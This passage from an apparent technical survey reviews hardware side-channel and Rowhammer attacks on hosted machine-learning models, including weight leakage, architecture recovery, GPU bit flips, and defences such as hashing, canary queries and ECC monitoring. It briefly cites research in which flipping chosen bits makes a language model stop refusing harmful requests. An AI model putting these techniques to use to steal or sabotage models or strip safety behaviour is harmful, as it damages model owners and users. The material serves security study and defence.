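These attacks all require a cloud that lets strangers share an FPGA, which Amazon's does not. Etim and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that Amazon still assigns each FPGA in its F1 and F2 servers to one customer at a time. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the F1 chips as "dedicated to the instance", meaning the rented server. Even the smaller F2 server in AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025) comes with a whole FPGA. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that no cloud sold shared FPGAs commercially.

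A survey, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), lists an attack on binarized networks that researchers ran on F1 servers. Customers do not share chips on these servers, so the researchers presumably put both the victim and the sensor on the FPGA themselves. The 2022 result is therefore an exception to the claim that recovering weights takes physical access, but it does not currently threaten any model in Amazon's cloud.

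### Energy counters in the processor

Intel and AMD processors estimate their own energy use so that software can manage power. This feature, Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), gives separate totals for parts of the machine, such as the processor cores and main memory. Linux used to let any program read these totals.

DeepTheft uses these totals to recover a network's architecture. Gao and colleagues ran the attacker and the victim in separate Docker containers on one machine. Containers are isolated environments that share one operating system, and cloud services often use them to run customers' programs. The attacker sent the model a single query and read the energy counters about 1,000 times a second while the model answered.

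The attacker first divides the recording into layers. This is difficult at such a low sampling rate, because a fully connected layer may last only one or two readings while a convolutional layer takes up more than half of the recording. Gao's team trained a neural network to label each reading with a layer type based on that reading and those around it. Other networks then estimated each layer's settings.

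The number of filters in a convolutional layer can take too many values for a classifier to learn them all, so the team estimated the layer's total arithmetic from its energy use and worked backwards. For example, suppose a layer has 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and an output of 56 by 56 positions. Each filter needs

$$3 \times 3 \times 64 \times 56 \times 56 \approx 1.8 \text{ million}$$

multiplications. If the energy trace suggests about 230 million in total, the layer has roughly 127 filters. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the answer is 128.

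Gao and colleagues trained the attack on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75 per cent accuracy and the layers' settings with an average F1 score of 99.6 per cent. Tests included the 152-layer ResNet-152. This is stronger evidence than that from the GPU timing attacks on short lists of known designs. However, the test architectures came from the same broad families as the training ones, such as VGG and ResNet, and the attack ran on CPUs, whereas large models run on GPUs.

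The counters are much too slow to show individual weights. They give 1,000 readings a second, so a core running at 3 GHz goes through three million cycles between readings, and each reading adds up the effects of a huge number of multiplications. PLATYPUS, an earlier attack, extracted encryption keys from the same counters by making the processor repeat the cipher many times within each reading, so that the same key affected the power draw repeatedly. A network, by contrast, uses a weight briefly and moves on to millions of others.

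PLATYPUS had already led Intel to make the readings coarser and Linux to deny them to ordinary users from version 5.10 onward. According to OSV's *GHSA-jq35-85cj-fj4p* (2023), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, programs running as the administrator inside a container could still get the readings, because they normally have the same privilege level as the administrator outside it. Docker blocked this access in versions 20.10.27, 23.0.8 and 24.0.7 after Gao's team reported the problem.

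Gao's team also found two routes that did not depend on Docker. A customer with control of a virtual machine could read the counters on at least one type of AWS server. The attack was also similarly accurate when it used the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users could read without a container.

### Power readings from a GPU

Nvidia's monitoring tools let ordinary users read a GPU's power draw and temperature. The sensors measure the whole chip, so splitting it into partitions with Multi-Instance GPU does not separate one customer's power use from another's.

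In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On a laptop GPU, a translation model's power draw climbed in steps because each new word gave the model a longer sequence to process. On an Nvidia A40, a server GPU, they recorded power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes. A classifier identified the model's family with 95 per cent accuracy for language models and 91.25 per cent for image models. It also identified the number of layers and attention heads, the units a transformer uses to relate words to each other. Each model contributed 80 recordings for training and 20 for testing, so the classifier was tested only on models it had already seen in training.

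Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn off the readings on partitioned GPUs and for confidential computing. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) shows the risk of leaving them on. The attacker used an ordinary account to read the power draw of an entire A100 while a language model ran in one partition, then inferred a user's age from what the model had retained of an earlier conversation. The attacker already knew the model, could make it process the same public text repeatedly, and had access to the session through the service. The attack therefore exposes a user's private information but does not help steal the model.

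### Numbers that slow an instruction down

A program's running time can also depend on the numbers it multiplies, even if the sequence of instructions is always the same. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (2020), Gongye, Fei and Wahl used this to recover weights. Many processors handle subnormal numbers much more slowly than others. In the usual 32-bit format, these are nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. On the Intel desktop processor they tested, an ordinary multiplication took 10 cycles and one with a subnormal result took 124.

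The attacker sets every input to zero except one, then lowers that input until the layer suddenly takes longer. At that point, the input times the weight has just dropped below the threshold. If the input is $a$ and the weight is $w$, then

$$|w| \approx \frac{1.18 \times 10^{-38}}{a}.$$

A jump at $a = 4.7 \times 10^{-38}$ therefore means the weight is about ±0.25. If the layer has several neurons, the time jumps once for each neuron's weight on that input. The attacker uses slow additions to work out which weights belong to the same neuron, and uses the network's outputs to find the signs.

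Gongye and colleagues report recovering all the weights and biases of multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. Timing can therefore reveal exact weights in some software. But the attacker has to know the architecture, choose the inputs freely and time each layer separately to within about 100 cycles, whereas a customer of a hosted model sees only the total time for a reply. The method also assumes the software processes neurons one after another, and it does not work on integer weights, because integers have no subnormal form.

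### Finding the zeros with Intel's matrix unit

Intel's recent server processors include AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), a unit for multiplying blocks of matrices. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX does not have the subnormal weakness, but that it works faster when its inputs contain zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with only zeros.

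THOR uses this difference to find out which of a network's weights are zero. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same server, sends inputs to the model and times the replies. A non-zero input takes extra time only when it is multiplied by a non-zero weight.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (0.7, 0, −1.2, 0). The attacker sends a random pattern of ones and zeros, then its opposite, and keeps whichever took clearly longer. The slower pattern always has ones in the first and third positions, because the neuron then has to compute with both non-zero weights. The second and fourth positions are one about half the time. After many pairs, the attacker can tell the non-zero weights from the zeros by counting how often each position is one.

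Dizani and colleagues tested this attack on a single-layer network with 64 weights. They classified 60 per cent of the weights correctly after five minutes and all 64 after 50 minutes. The attack reveals one yes-or-no fact about each weight, not its value or sign, so it recovered 64 bits in total. In a larger network, the attacker would have to separate each layer's small timing differences from those of the other layers.

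A map of the zeros would still show an attacker which parts of a network its owner had removed to save computation, and Rakin expects this kind of coarse information to help in training a functional copy.

The effect is measurable only after AMX has been idle for a while. Keeping the unit active would prevent the attack but use 2.6 to 12.3 per cent more power.

### A matrix unit that leaks whether it is awake

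The GateBleed attack uses the power-saving feature itself. According to *GATEBLEED*, AMX shuts down in stages when idle. A single multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully powered and about 20,000 if it has been idle long enough to reach the deepest stage. The delay does not depend on the numbers being multiplied, so it reveals only whether something has used the unit recently.

A program on the same processor core as a model can tell whether the model has just used AMX by timing a multiplication of its own, which runs faster if it has. This leaks information about any model that uses AMX only under certain conditions, such as the expert choices described earlier. The attack also detected, with 99.72 per cent accuracy, whether a six-layer image network had stopped early on an input. The researchers had made both paths take about the same time, so the network's running time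 would not have revealed this.

An attacker can use early exits to guess whether a given sentence was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so a model that can stop early often stops sooner on them. On a small 24-layer transformer, the attack was right 81 per cent of the time. The attack threatens the privacy of the training data but does not reveal the value of any weight.

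GateBleed can also work over a network, without any attacker code on the server, if the server's existing software contains a Spectre-type flaw. Processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early, discarding the results if the guess was wrong. In flawed code, an attacker can make a secret bit determine whether AMX wakes up during this early run. The unit's state then affects how long the server takes to reply, even though the processor has discarded the result.

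On a busy office network, with one network hop between the attacker and the server, this attack leaked about 0.07 bits per second, or one bit every 15 seconds. Normal variation in the reply times was larger than the 20,000-cycle signal, so the attacker had to repeat the measurement hundreds of times for each bit. NetSpectre, an earlier attack of this kind, could not reliably leak one byte on the same network.

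The demonstration leaked a single test byte. In principle, such a flaw can expose any memory the vulnerable program can read, which could include weights. At the measured speed, leaking a two-byte weight would take four minutes, which is too slow to copy a model with billions of weights. An encryption key or password is a more realistic target because it is short.

Intel confirmed the problem, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants on its servers. THOR still worked on a server with that update. Operating systems could also turn AMX off whenever the processor switches programs, so that a program cannot tell whether the previous one used AMX. *GATEBLEED* estimates that this would increase power consumption by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on how often the processor switches programs.

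## Leaking some weight bits and training the rest

DeepSteal, an attack that Rakin and colleagues published in 2021, uses an ordinary program on the same machine as a model to recover some of the model's weight bits, then fills in the rest by training. On small image classifiers, the resulting copy was fairly accurate, and inputs generated with it were very effective at fooling the original.

### Rowhammer as a way of reading

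Rowhammer attacks usually damage data. DeepSteal can use the same effect to read data because whether a weak memory cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. A cell holding 0 flips most easily when both neighbours hold 1. According to *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022), an overview of the field, an earlier attack called RAMBleed used this dependence to leak an encryption key from OpenSSH, a remote-login program.

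In DeepSteal, the weak cell and one of its neighbours belong to the attacker, and the other neighbour holds a bit of the victim's data. The attacker can set the weak cell to 0 and their own neighbouring bit to 1, then hammer. If the cell flips, the victim's bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The attacker never reads or changes the victim's memory directly, so the model keeps working normally. RAMBleed needed a copy of the secret on each side of the weak cell, but machine-learning software keeps only one copy of the weights, so Rakin and colleagues adapted the method to work with one.

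Each round reveals only the bits that lie next to weak cells, which made up 0.017 per cent of the memory on the test machine. The attacker therefore has to repeat the process many times with the weights in different positions. Hammering took about four minutes per round when the attacker looked only for the most useful bits, and about six minutes when looking for all the bits.

DeepSteal was the first attack to leak weights in this way, but researchers had already recovered weights by causing hardware faults. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) calculated weights almost exactly by reversing the sign of intermediate values in a network's computation. That attacker has to interfere with the computation, whereas a DeepSteal attacker only needs to use memory beside the weights.

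### What the top bits reveal

The networks that Rakin and colleagues attacked stored each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127. For example, 77 is stored as 01001101. The top bit gives the sign, and each bit after it halves the range of possible values.

| Bits known, from the top | Range left | Values left | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | 256 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 128 | 63.5 |
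| 01 | 64 to 127 | 64 | 95.5 |
| 010 | 64 to 95 | 32 | 79.5 |
| 0100 | 64 to 79 | 16 | 71.5 |
| All eight | 77 | 1 | 77 |

The lower bits are of little use without the top ones. If the attacker knows only that the last bit is 1, the weight could be any odd number from −127 to 127. The attacker therefore ignores a leaked bit unless all the bits above it have leaked too.

Rakin and colleagues measured the leak on ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights. After 4,000 rounds, they had recovered the top bit of more than 90 per cent of the weights in almost every layer, and all eight bits of 55 to 63 per cent.

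### Training inside the ranges

The attacker then builds a network with the same architecture. Fully recovered weights keep their exact values throughout training. Partly recovered weights start at the midpoint of their range and have to stay inside it, so a weight with the known top bits 01 starts at 95.5 and can move between 64 and 127. The remaining weights start at random values and train freely. Training minimises

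$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert W^l - W^l_{\text{mean}} \rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on labelled examples, $W^l$ holds the weights in layer $l$, and $W^l_{\text{mean}}$ holds the midpoints of their ranges. The second term pulls partly recovered weights towards their midpoints, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Towards the end, the attacker drops this term and the range limits for some final adjustments.

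For CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes, Rakin and colleagues trained on 4,096 labelled images, about 8 per cent of the original training set, and did not use the victim's answers. The table compares the resulting copies with a network trained on the same images by an attacker who knows only the architecture. The lower rows give the original model's accuracy on adversarial inputs made with each copy, so a low number means a successful attack.

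| Measure | Architecture only | With top bits (10.4 days) | With all usable bits (17.3 days) | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ResNet-18 | 72.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy, ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy, VGG-11 | 70.9% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Under attack, ResNet-18 | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Under attack, ResNet-34 | 63.5% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
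| Under attack, VGG-11 | 62.1% | 26.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |

Stopping the leak early greatly reduced the benefit. After 3.9 days of leaking top bits, the ResNet-18 copy was only 77.0 per cent accurate, and the original was still 54.8 per cent accurate on adversarial inputs made with the copy.

The times for the other networks are less certain. Rakin and colleagues appear to have applied the leak rates from ResNet-18 to all three networks, although their VGG-11 has 132 million weights, 12 times as many as ResNet-18. Leaking the same share of VGG-11's bits would probably take much longer than the time in the table.

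The architecture-only copy is also a weak baseline. MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples, reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on another network, Wide-ResNet-28, without leaked bits, while DeepSteal reached 90.4 per cent. The benefit of the leak was clearer for adversarial inputs. In a separate comparison, inputs made with a substitute of a different design, Inception-V1, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.5 per cent, while DeepSteal's inputs lowered it to 1.2 per cent.

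Harder tasks gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leaked bits raised the copy's accuracy from 32.8 to 59.8 per cent, still about ten points below the original. On a set of traffic signs, the architecture-only copy was already 98.7 per cent accurate, so the leaked bits could add very little. They did make adversarial inputs more effective there, but the original still classified 43.5 per cent of those inputs correctly.

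### Which assumptions hold for a language model

DeepSteal assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture. This is realistic for a model based on a published design, but the GPU timing attacks described earlier have not yet recovered an unfamiliar architecture.

Getting training data may be less of a problem for language models, because they learn by predicting the next word and so can train on ordinary text. There is also some evidence that a damaged language model is easy to repair. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about one bit per weight, then restored nearly all of its accuracy with a little further training. The same training left a network with random weights at chance level. However, they had all the weights and could choose what to keep, while a DeepSteal attacker has to work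 with whichever bits leak.

The attack's requirements are harder to meet in a cloud. The attacker detects when the model is reading its weights by using Flush+Reload, which needs shared memory, and most clouds have turned memory sharing off. Rakin and colleagues suggest Prime+Probe as a replacement but do not report results with it. The attacker's program also has to run on the same processor core as the model and occupy most of the machine's memory. A provider that gives each customer separate cores and a fixed amount of memory would make both very difficult. Encrypting the processor's memory would also help, because the attacker would leak only encrypted bits.

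For a large model, DeepSteal's least realistic assumption is that the weights are in the processor's memory. Rakin and colleagues ran their networks on a desktop Intel processor with eight gigabytes of DDR3, an old type of memory. A large language model's weights are in the processor's memory mainly when the service starts. DeepSteal also has to move the weights between rounds, but Jain and colleagues describe GPU weights as staying in place during serving. GPUBreach does flip bits in GPU memory, but it reads that memory directly instead of using DeepSteal's method.

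Even without these obstacles, the attack would be slow. It took 10.4 days to leak most of the top bits of 11 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with seven billion would take about 18 years. The method might speed up on a larger model, since more of the memory would hold weights, but it would have to run hundreds of times faster to finish in 10.4 days.

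### Solving for the weights with help from a probe

Other researchers combine hardware signals with mathematics. A neuron with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, switches on or off at a boundary, as in the earlier zero-skipping example. An attacker who finds enough points on that boundary can calculate the neuron's weights up to a common factor.

Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - 4x_2 + 6$ before ReLU. The attacker does not know these numbers, but finds that the neuron switches at the inputs (−3, 0) and (−1, 1). Setting the first weight to 1 gives two equations:

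$$-3 + b = 0, \qquad -1 + w_2 + b = 0.$$

The solution is $b = 3$ and $w_2 = -2$, so the recovered neuron is $x_1 - 2x_2 + 3$, half the original. The next layer's weights can make up for the missing factor of 2, but the sign must be correct because reversing it would swap the neuron's on and off states.

Earlier attackers looked for these boundaries using only the model's answers, usually by measuring tiny changes in its output scores. This requires very precise scores, and pooling layers, which keep only a summary of several values, can hide the changes. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an electromagnetic probe on a microcontroller to detect whether a neuron is in the same state for two inputs. If the states differ, a boundary lies between the inputs, and the attacker repeatedly halves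 the interval to find a point very close to it, which takes about 40 comparisons per point. The attacker needs only the model's final label, not its scores, and can solve one layer at a time.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Copy agrees with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 935,370 | About 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | About 67 million | 93.2% |
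| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | About 400,000 | 88.4% |

For the small MobileNet, a network trained on the same queries and answers, but without the probe, agreed with the original only 21.1 per cent of the time. Adversarial inputs made with the extracted copies fooled the originals in about 90 to 99 per cent of cases. Most of the copies' remaining errors came from the last layer, which the attacker had to train on the model's answers because it has no ReLU. With the true last layer, the MobileNet copy agreed with the original 99.56 per cent of the time.

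These results assume perfect probe readings. Coqueret and colleagues judged a neuron's state correctly from a single trace 85.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, almost none of the 40-step searches would find the right value. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy to 99.9 per cent, but it also requires 13 times as many traces, which would be close to a billion for the larger networks.

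This is also a physical attack on a small chip. Coqueret and colleagues did not test networks without ReLU, and many language models use smoother activation functions with no sharp switching point. Queries alone can still reveal part of a large model. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a language model this way.

Other combined attacks also start from physical access. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes researchers who recovered the architecture of a binarized network on an FPGA from electromagnetic traces, then copied the network's behaviour with ordinary queries. Coqueret and colleagues mention a 2023 attack that, like DeepSteal, recovers some weight bits and trains the rest, but requires the attacker to fully control the device.

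### When only a small addition is secret

An attacker has much less to steal if the victim has adapted an open model with LoRA. The additional weights that LoRA trains for each large matrix $W$ form two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the adapted layer as

$$h = Wx + \alpha BAx,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. With $r = 16$, the two matrices together have

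$$2 \times 16 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$$

weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

The seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, so adapting two such matrices in each layer gives 64 × 131,072, or about 8.4 million, secret weights. These are 0.12 per cent of the model and take up 17 megabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 14 gigabytes for the whole model. A much larger adaptation, with rank 64 on all seven large matrices in each layer, would have about 160 million weights, or 2.3 per cent of the model.

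The smaller addition therefore has fewer weights than the ResNet-18 that DeepSteal attacked, but it would normally be in GPU memory. Physical attacks would still be slow. At the speed of BarraCUDA, the electromagnetic attack on small GPUs, calculating 8.4 million weights would take one GPU about 96 years, although many GPUs could share the work.

*Kraken* suggests that an attacker with enough computing power could recover a small LoRA addition even if each measurement mixes several weights in a sum. In the worst case, the attacker has to guess the target weight and the unknown rest of the sum together, which gives about 22 trillion combinations per weight. Testing them all for 8.4 million weights at a billion combinations a second would take nearly 6,000 years on one GPU. The attacker would also have to hold the rest of the sum constant, which cannot easily be done with a language model.

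Some owners add $\alpha BA$ to $W$ before serving the model, so memory no longer contains the two thin matrices separately. The low bits of each weight are then the ones worth stealing. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 77 to 79, its top six bits stay the same, and the attacker already knows them from the public model. In an attack like DeepSteal on an unknown model, by contrast, the low bits are the hardest to use.

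The attacker does not need to read every weight, because a matrix of rank $r$ can be reconstructed from $r$ suitable rows and $r$ suitable columns. Suppose the difference between the private and public weights is a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1, with first row (2, 4) and first column (2, 3). The second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing number is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 16, 16 rows and 16 columns would be enough in exact arithmetic, and they contain less than 1 per cent of the entries. Rounding makes the differences less exact, so a real attacker would need more.

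The attacker also has to find out which open model the owner started from. *GPUBreach* describes a method for doing this once the attacker has read weights from GPU memory. The method compares simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. It reliably distinguished model families such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, but gave the same scores to the original Llama 2, its chat version and another company's fine-tuned version. The statistics therefore do not reveal which version the owner is using.

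Small additions to a model may also be easier to copy without any hardware attack. *StolenLoRA* (2025) attacks adapted vision models by sending them artificially generated images and training a new addition on their outputs. It concentrates on images for which the copy's predictions are uncertain, to keep the number of queries low.

*VeilTune* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models where one company owns the private addition and another supplies the data for further training. In two of the three systems attacked, the data owner sees only the model's raw output scores on its own inputs, but it can still fit a copy of the addition by adjusting a new one until the scores match. An owner who protects a small addition from hardware attacks therefore also has to limit what customers can learn from the model's answers.

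## Damaging a hosted model with flipped bits in GPU memory

An attacker can break a hosted model without recovering its weights. A program that shares a GPU with an image classifier can flip one well-placed bit and reduce the classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. Researchers have also ruined models by altering the code that runs them while leaving the weights unchanged.

### How one bit can ruin a network

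Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits $e$ and ten fraction bits $m$. The value of an ordinary number in this format is

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

The weight 0.125 is $2^{-3}$, so its five exponent bits hold 12, or 01100 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits from 0 to 1 gives 11100, or 28, and the weight becomes $2^{13}$ = 8,192. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$ = 65,536. Flipping any other bit in the weight changes it far less.

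| Bit that flips | 0.125 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 8,192 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.25 |
| Sign bit | −0.125 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.1875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.12512 |

Nearly all the weights in a typical trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. To change that bit, the attacker needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1.

Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 1 by the damaged weight, and its other products add up to 2. Its output should be 2.125 but is now 8,194. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies this number by a weight. One with a weight of 0.05 gets about 410 from it, and one with a weight of −0.03 gets about −246, while their other inputs might add up to only a few units. The next layer's outputs therefore depend almost entirely on the damaged neuron and hardly at all on the picture. By the last layer, the network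 may give nearly the same answer to every image. ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, has 1,000 categories, so a network in this state is right about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Some weights are much better targets than others. If a weight's input is always zero, the flip has no effect. If the weight was −0.125, flipping its top exponent bit makes the neuron's sum hugely negative. A network that sets negative sums to zero then loses that neuron, which usually matters little. Lin and colleagues report that in an earlier simulation, almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit.

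### What GPUHammer did

Lin and colleagues produced such flips on a real GPU in 2025. They hammered four banks (separate blocks of memory rows) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. After 30 hours on each bank, they found eight bits that flipped, at least one in every bank. Only two of the eight flipped from 0 to 1 at a position that could hold the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight.

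These two bits were enough to bring all five ImageNet classifiers the team attacked below 1 per cent accuracy in the worst of 50 attempts per model. ResNet-50 lost 80 percentage points. The 50 attempts took about half an hour, and the team shifted the victim's data between them so that the weak bit fell on a different weight each time. With one of the two bits, the models had lost more than 99 per cent of their accuracy on average after eight attempts. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack did not work on 32-bit weights, because none of the eight bits lined up with their top exponent bit.

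The attacker did not need to know which weight the flip would hit. However, the GPU had to run the attacker's and the victim's programs in turns while keeping both sets of data in memory, and ECC had to be off. The attacker also had to get the victim's weights stored on a weak row. Lin and colleagues managed this because the victim's software used a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately. Holding freed memory back, or reusing it in random order, would have made this harder.

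These conditions exclude many hosted models. Lin and colleagues expect Nvidia's partitioning feature, Multi-Instance GPU, and its confidential computing mode to block the attack, because both keep different customers' data out of the same bank. They found no flips on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. The A100 may still be vulnerable, because the error correction built into its HBM2e chips can hide single flips. On workstation cards, however, the conditions are realistic. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

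Weak bits are also no longer scarce. In 2026, *GPUThor* reported about 57,000 flips in four banks of an A6000 with ECC off, and even more on the related A5000.

Language models are also vulnerable. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues reduced a language model's accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero by flipping one bit. They had searched for the most damaging bits, and random flips did much less harm. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues found that flipping a few chosen bits can also make an open language model stop refusing harmful requests.

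### Crashing a card that has ECC on

ECC repairs single flips, which stops GPUHammer, but an attacker can still take a model offline by causing double flips, which ECC can detect but not repair. When an A6000 detects such an error, the driver stops every program on the card, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. The GPUThor attack caused about one such crash an hour on an A6000. The estimated rate on an A5000 is one every 20 minutes.

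Resetting a cloud server takes about 0.3 hours on average, so one crash an hour would keep the service down for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each of these errors. On the test card, one bank ran out of spares within 18 hours, and the card marked itself as defective.

Data-centre GPUs are better protected against this. From the A100 onwards, they can usually limit the damage to the program that hit the error, and *GPUThor* reports no flips on the HBM cards tested.

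### Changing the code instead of the weights

An attacker who can write to any part of GPU memory can damage the code that multiplies a model's weights and leave the weights themselves unchanged. *GPUBreach* gained this access by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, and targeted cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. Many different models use the same copy of cuBLAS's code.

The researchers looked for a branch, an instruction that can make a program jump to another part of its code, whose removal would spoil the results without crashing the program. The library contained more than 5,000 branches. They removed branches at random 1,000 times over 24 hours and found none that ruined every model. A more systematic search on one classifier, AlexNet, found a suitable branch in under two hours. Removing it also ruined the other four classifiers.

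The table compares this result with GPUHammer's. Both teams used the same five networks.

| Network | Original accuracy | One flipped weight bit | One removed branch | Change in running time, branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% | +1.3% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% | −4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% | −6.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% | −2.9% |
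| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% | −6.6% |

An operator can detect a flipped weight with a checksum, a short number calculated from the weights that changes if they change. It does not detect the removed branch, because every weight is still correct. The operator would have to check the library's code in GPU memory, which users normally cannot see.

This attack is only partly stealthy, despite its description in *GPUBreach*. Monitoring for crashes, invalid answers or slow replies would miss it, but anyone who compared the answers with the pictures would see the problem at once. Finding the cause would be much harder, since the model file and the weights in memory would both pass inspection.

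An attacker can disrupt a model on a GPU without touching GPU memory. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to flip one bit in the code that the server's main processor runs to decide which compiled program the GPU should run next. Depending on the bit, four language models either produced gibberish or gave exactly the right answers 97 to 125 times more slowly. ECC on the GPU doesn't protect against this attack, because the flipped bit is in the main processor's memory.

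The attacker had to know the serving software and run a program on the same physical server, and the server's memory had to be vulnerable to Rowhammer. They did not need to know anything about the model. A company that rents whole servers for its model would not normally share them with other customers.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

Many checks run only when a model loads, so they miss bits that Rowhammer flips later. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured how long it takes to calculate a cryptographic hash, a type of checksum that an attacker cannot realistically forge. Hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. An RTX A6000 GPU was up to 269 times faster, which suggests a time of around a tenth of a second. Sentry uses the GPU to verify a model as it enters GPU memory, but it would not detect a bit flipped an hour later.

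An operator could repeat the check, and the extra work would depend on how often it ran. A language model typically reads all its weights from memory for each new round of tokens, so a full check every round would roughly double those reads. *FATCAT* (2026) suggests checking only the most sensitive layers, using idle time or running the check at fixed intervals. At Sentry's best speed, checking a 16-gigabyte model would take about 0.2 seconds, so a check every minute would use about 0.3 per cent of the GPU's time, though users could still receive wrong answers for up to a minute.

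Specialised hardware could close that gap. *SILK* (2026) proposes an accelerator that checks weights and other data as they arrive from memory. The checks added 0.41 per cent to the time needed to read a model with half a billion weights. Existing GPUs would not benefit, because the design needs extra circuits.

*SANAI* (2026) also repairs the damage, using check bits stored inside the weights. On a model of similar size, it found and corrected between 1 and 100 flips in all 20 trials, with no false alarms.

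These methods protect only the weights, except for SILK, which is also designed for the intermediate data that a model produces as it runs. Serving software keeps a cache of intermediate results for text that the model has already read, and can share it between requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) shows that damage from a flip in this cache keeps growing, because the software never checks a cached block before reusing it. The proposed fix is to hash each block when the software stores it and again whenever a request reuses it.

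### Canary queries

Operators can also test the model's behaviour with a canary query, a fixed input whose correct result they have stored. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a test input of about 200 tokens and compares the numbers in the model's final layer with the stored ones. It compares these numbers instead of the model's answer because a small error may change them without changing the chosen word.

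LM-Fix detected more than 94 per cent of single flips and nearly all multiple flips. Running its test after every prompt added about 1 to 7.7 per cent to running time. The operator can hold back each reply until the model passes the test. LM-Fix can also recalculate damaged weights from redundant data that takes up 1.9 to 5 per cent as much memory as the model.

A canary query tests the calculation as well as the weights, so it should also expose a removed branch in cuBLAS, provided the test uses the same library code as ordinary requests. However, Wang and colleagues report that both of their attacks got past LM-Fix. The slow attack leaves the model's results correct, so checking them cannot reveal it. An operator could catch it by timing the replies, since a hundredfold delay is easy to notice.

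### Error counters

On a GPU with ECC enabled, the operator can also look for signs of hammering. The card counts the errors it corrects, and reading the counter adds almost no overhead beyond that of ECC. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), Nvidia advises customers to monitor reports of corrected errors, and the GPUThor researchers recommend treating a sudden rise in them as an attack in progress.

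Hammering four banks of an A6000 with ECC on produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it wrongly treated as a single flip. With ECC off, the same type of card had produced tens of thousands of flips, nearly all of them single. An attacker searching for a rare triple flip is therefore likely to trigger many ordinary corrections first, which would probably give early warning of the attack.

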